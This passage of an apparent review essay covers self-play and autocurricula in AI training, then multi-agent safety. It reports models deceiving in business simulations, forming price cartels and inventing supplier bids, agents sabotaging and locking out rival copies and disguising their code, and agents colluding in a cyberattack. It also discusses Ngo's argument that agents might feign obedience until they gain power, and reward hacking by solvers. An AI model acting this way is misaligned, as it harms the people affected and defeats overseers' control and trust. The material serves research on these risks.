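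After about 200 rounds, the solver had proved more of the 3,323 statements than a related model with 671 billion parameters could prove in four attempts each. The smaller solver isn't necessarily better at mathematics, because it had tried each statement about 1,600 times and trained on its successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same statements is a more informative comparison, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that self-play would eventually prove about 7 per cent more. Self-play also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 statements that ordinary training had never proved, although it had about twice as many attempts in total.

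The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | What happened to the setter's problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | They stayed about as long and complex as the original statements | Estimated limit of 67.1% of statements proved |
| No guide | Over 80% became "this or that" statements, and conclusions grew almost ten times as long | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
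| Setter never trained | The solver soon mastered them | Worse than without the guide, but better than ordinary training |
| No guide, and setter not shown the unproved statements | They were hard but irrelevant | No better than ordinary training |

The third row is direct evidence that the setter should keep adapting. The frozen setter began with the same abilities as the one that learned, but its solver ran out of useful problems. The grid experiment with attackers and defenders lacked this control.

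The guide's effect on the estimated limit is small, given that these estimates vary by about 1.1 points, but the full method was ahead throughout training. Without the guide, the setter earned its reward with problems whose difficulty served no useful purpose. Even the full method approaches a limit, with about a third of the statements still unproved.

The solver can also cause the stall. With a different training algorithm, its answers became so predictable that it solved a given problem either every time or never. The setter received no reward in either case, so it had no way to learn which problems were better. Self-play then did no better than that algorithm alone.

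### How the loop breaks down

In many other experiments, training stops helping much sooner or makes the solver worse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied why. Their setter wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict what each program would print. A filter ran every program twice and let it into the training data only if it worked and printed the same thing both times.

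The solver's accuracy rose from about 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent with the filter. Without it, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under all four reward combinations the researchers tried.

Training failed in two ways. In some runs, the solver was rewarded when its 16 answers to a problem agreed. It learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong, and earned the full reward. In other runs, its reward depended on the correct answer, but the setter wrote programs whose output varied each time they were executed. Nobody could predict these outputs reliably, so the solver had nothing to learn from them.

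Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tested was enough without it. Their second experiment, which used a simple language in which a program always gives the same output, limits that claim. There, solvers rewarded for correct answers barely improved without the filter, but they did not collapse. The filter seems essential when the setter can write problems that have no stable answer.

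The filter prevented collapse, but the solver's learning, fast at first, slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440. By then, fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's programs were getting into the training data. When the researchers loosened the filter after 150 steps to let in 5 per cent of the faulty programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48 per cent instead of 69.

Other studies find that setters run out of variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that setters return to earlier kinds of problem from one round to the next, another form of strategy cycle, and that they write problems that differ in wording but require the same reasoning. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that this stagnation begins early, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity do not detect it.

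Better rewards for the setter may help. Equally hard problems are not always equally instructive, so *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards problems that change the solver's network in the same direction as training on a set of reference tasks would. In Lean, this method proved as many statements as one that rewarded only difficulty, using 40 per cent less computing time.

Tasks such as writing essays have no correct answer to check, so a third model has to judge the results. If the judge never improves, the solver eventually has nothing more to learn from its scores. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the judge as well. They gave it pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. For example, the solver's answer should beat the setter's, because only the solver has practised answering. Their models kept improving for at least ten rounds, while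 models trained with two earlier methods got worse after the second. Even so, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists keeping problems varied and suitably difficult as unsolved for tasks without checkable answers.

### Nine models set tasks for each other

In *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), nine leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote interactive tasks for each other. Each task came with a hint, and the aim was for the other models to fail without the hint and pass with it. After seeing how the others had played, each model could revise its tasks once.

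The revisions made the tasks harder. The share of attempts that succeeded without the hint fell from 84.9 to 78.5 per cent, and the benefit of the hint rose from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points. A second draft might have been better anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from watching opponents.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks, but smaller models wrote the hardest ones. Jin and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, by how often each solved the other's tasks, and found no rock-paper-scissors cycle in any of the 84 possible groups of three. The models therefore seem closer to a simple ranking, but the comparison covers nine models after a single revision, and none of them was trained between rounds. Cycles might still appear if the models kept adapting to each other.

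### When an outside model picks the next task

In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, a language model that can interpret video helps choose the agents' training tasks rather than competing against them. A team of agents trains on one battle from a fixed list of StarCraft scenarios. The model then receives recordings of the team, the team's win rate, and a list of past tasks, and recommends the next scenario. A simple program matches the recommendation to the closest valid name on the list.

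Video can show progress that the score doesn't reflect. In one scenario, the team gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0 per cent, so a method based only on results might have abandoned the task. The model continued with it, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent. Overall, the video-based method produced better curricula than both a version without video and methods based on numerical scores.

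The tasks respond to the team's progress, but the curriculum is still designed. People wrote the list of tasks, and the model that chooses from it is not rewarded when the team fails and is not trained on the result. Bailey and colleagues' setter, by contrast, is trained on how the solver performs, so the solver's progress changes which problems are worth setting. Its curriculum is partly designed, because people chose the statements to prove and wrote the guide's scoring rules.

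## What the findings imply for AI safety

Developers usually try to make an AI system safe by rewarding the behaviour they want. An autocurriculum complicates this because the agents learn much of their behaviour by responding to one another. In *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo (2020) considers what might happen if researchers used autocurricula to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad cognitive skills like a person's.

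### Skills that nobody rewarded

Ngo argues that AGI may need a much richer curriculum of tasks than people can design by hand, since programs had mastered Go and StarCraft without acquiring very general abilities. Self-play supplies tasks of suitable difficulty automatically, and large simulated worlds with many agents might do the same for a wider range of skills. The main evidence that this could work is human evolution.

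Ngo predicts that agents trained this way will show their most intelligent behaviour in skills that their reward doesn't directly encourage. For example, agents competing for virtual food might get more of it by working out the physics of their world, inventing ways to communicate or forming coalitions. Researchers would care far more about these skills than about the food. But the skills are hard to recognise and reward directly, so researchers would probably keep rewarding food and rely on competition to produce the skills.

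The agents might also acquire dangerous motives. An agent that always did better by amassing resources might come to want them for their own sake. If a company then briefly trained it to work as a chief executive, it might give up that goal, or it might realise that it could amass more in the long run by pretending to obey until it had more power. Either way, it would look like a good executive. Ngo thinks pretence is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, while giving up the goal means undoing very long training.

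Penalising bad behaviour in the simulated world may not help, because it is often unclear what counts as bad there. Taking another agent's food might be a fault, or it might be the competition the researchers wanted.

### Training agents to obey

Ngo therefore proposes training agents to want to obey people, instead of training particular behaviours. People would give the agents instructions inside the simulation, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want. Otherwise, an agent that only wanted food would seem obedient when told to gather it.

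Other essays in the same series, *Shaping safer goals*, suggest further methods. A powerful agent that sees little could share a goal with a weaker agent that sees more, which would give the powerful agent a reason to follow the weaker one's instructions. Researchers could use competition only until general skills appear and then switch to simpler training. They could also limit how many agents work together or how much the agents communicate. Ngo calls all these ideas speculative and is not confident in any of them.

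Commenters on the original essay raised several objections. If a program measures obedience to the instruction "jump" by time off the ground, agents may learn to jump off cliffs. Agents might obey only because disobedience gets them killed in the simulation, and stop obeying once they leave it. And if agents obey a voice from the sky, a rival can climb a tree and shout "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any instruction not in exactly the usual format. This last objection is specific to autocurricula, because the agents' rivals would exploit obedience.

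Another commenter applied the chief-executive example to Ngo's proposal, arguing that agents might follow instructions only because doing so helps them survive and gain resources. Ngo replied that obedience training could begin perhaps 20 per cent of the way through training instead of 99 per cent, and could push directly against the agents' earlier motives, but agreed that the concern remained.

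Two reviewers for an AI alignment newsletter thought the general topic was important. One wanted to see experiments with current methods before accepting the proposals. The other did not particularly expect the proposals to be useful, but wasn't sure.

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo distinguished the claim that multi-agent training is a likely route to AGI from the claim that it is a dangerous one, and did not endorse all eight claims as stated. The argument for danger is that competition with other people may have made humans deceptive and manipulative. A commenter pointed out that honesty evolved among people too. Another replied that it did so because groups benefited when their members could make honest commitments, and that this pressure may be missing between AI systems and people. Abrantes and colleagues' agents learned to spare relatives when their reward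 counted those relatives, which fits the view that behavior depends on the conditions in which it develops.

### What the experiments support

The hide-and-seek results support Ngo's central prediction on a small scale. No one could have anticipated from the reward alone that the agents would use ramps or exploit flaws in the simulated physics.

Ngo also expects that most of the agents' behaviour won't depend much on the specific reward. The experiments give less support to this. Tsutsui and colleagues' slow pairs of hunters divided into a chaser and a blocker when they shared the reward for a catch, but much less clearly when they didn't. Li and colleagues' prey began to swirl in a circle after the researchers added a small penalty for touching a wall. Both behaviours depended on the reward, even though neither was rewarded directly. Designers may therefore have more influence than Ngo suggests,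 at least in small worlds.

These worlds are also far narrower than the ones Ngo has in mind. The hide-and-seek agents stopped finding new strategies, and practice at building forts did not help them build another kind of shelter. That skill did not carry over even to a similar task in much the same world, so it would be rash to assume that a motive would carry over from a simulation to an office. But transfer is possible, as the Avida prey showed.

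Today's most capable models are trained in the opposite order from the agents in Ngo's scenario. They first learn from text written by people and only later train as agents, sometimes alongside other agents. If motives formed early are hard to change, as Ngo argues, competition late in training should do less harm than prolonged competition from the start.

### Selection pressures

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond simulated worlds. Its many authors include Leibo and Hughes, two of the four who wrote the 2019 essay on autocurricula. The report describes selection acting on AI systems in two ways. Training adjusts a model towards behaviour that scores well, and then developers, customers and regulators decide which models to copy, replace or ban.

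The ability to deceive is a capability, while a tendency to deceive is a disposition, which is more like a character trait. Competition might select for dispositions such as aggression, dishonesty or spite, especially if it rewards agents for doing better than others. Suppose two trading agents each earn 10 points, and one can sabotage the other, which would reduce its own total to 9 and its rival's to 4. An agent rewarded for its own total would lose a point by doing this, but one rewarded for its lead over its rival would gain five.

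Models can also learn harmful dispositions from human data. For example, people often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and a model that learns this from their writing may negotiate badly.

In one experiment, groups of language models played a game that tests cooperation, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude models kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 models started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini models often stayed below 60 per cent. The same selection process can therefore have different results depending on the model it starts with.

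Hammond and colleagues cite the hide-and-seek experiment, despite its limits, and warn that once AI systems are widely used, they could adapt to one another and develop ever-greater abilities for purposes that people do not understand.

### Telling a disposition from a skill

To show that competition caused a harmful disposition, researchers could start with identical copies of one model. One copy would train against opponents that keep learning to exploit it. A second would train for just as long against equally skilled opponents that never change, and a third with partners that share its reward. The researchers would then give all three a new task in which their partners are unfamiliar and lying brings no advantage.

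Researchers would also need to tell each of the three copies to lie. If all three can lie convincingly on request but only the first does so unprompted, its disposition has changed. The first copy may only have gained a skill if the other two can't lie convincingly when told to. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment several times and test the copies again after further training on ordinary work. Hammond and colleagues say it is largely unknown whether rewards for relative performance make agents more prone to conflict, and whether such effects survive later training.

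The nearest evidence comes from two commercial models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, and this training contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic left the training out for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

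*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reports no deception or power-seeking, but the model still formed price cartels, less often than earlier models did. Anderson (2026) therefore overstates the improvement in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* by saying that a list of behaviours including illegal cartels had disappeared.

Later models behaved worse again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids while reaching a record average balance of $11,182.

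This evidence falls well short of the test above. Anthropic removed the business training and the adversarial training together, so the pursuit of profit could have caused the dishonesty without any competition. Anthropic gives no figures for the effect and does not say whether the adversarial agents were also learning. Bargaining skill declined along with dishonesty, so the two are hard to separate. Still, if Anthropic is right about the cause, limited training was enough to change a model's conduct, which is some evidence against the idea that only a long early period of competition is dangerous.

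### Instability without learning

Agents can also cause problems by reacting to each other, even when none of them is learning. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one seller always charges 30 per cent more than the other, and the other always charges 1 per cent less than the first. Each round of updates multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, or about 1.29. A $50 book would reach $24 million in about 52 rounds without either rule changing.

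Hammond and colleagues call this a feedback loop and discuss it alongside other destabilising dynamics. Their main example is the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

Learning adds further kinds of instability. For example, when several agents with partly conflicting interests use Q-learning, their policies can cycle and never settle. Some systems of learning agents are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, and chaos can become the norm as the number of agents grows. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos among leading AI systems. They suggest that regulators could require pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes set limits, or less frequent learning updates.

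### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an escalating conflict between already-trained language models. The researchers gave three copies of the same model access to the same Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. They ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

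All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code to keep rivals from removing it. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, and others ended when all but one gave up. In still others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to intervene.

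Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some episodes one agent first locked out the others and later reversed this. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language ran fastest. The agent responsible for the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

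The conflict was not an autocurriculum because it did not train the agents, although their moves and countermoves resemble an arms race. The agents adjusted their tactics within an episode, but the next episode began with the same model. The experiment also does not show where the tendency to fight came from. The models differed in many ways besides any competitive training, and persistence alone might explain much of the sabotage. One useful control would replace the rivals with an automatic process that kept undoing the agent's work.

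The experiment shows which behaviours further training could strengthen. Anthropic calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, as evolution did on people. If agents learned from repeated conflicts in such environments, an autocurriculum could emerge, and its direction would depend on the reward. Rewarding each agent for completing its own version would favour lockouts, while a shared reward would favour an early truce.

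Rewarding cooperation has risks too. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated a cyberattack on another company, Hugging Face. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. Some of the agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were taking part.
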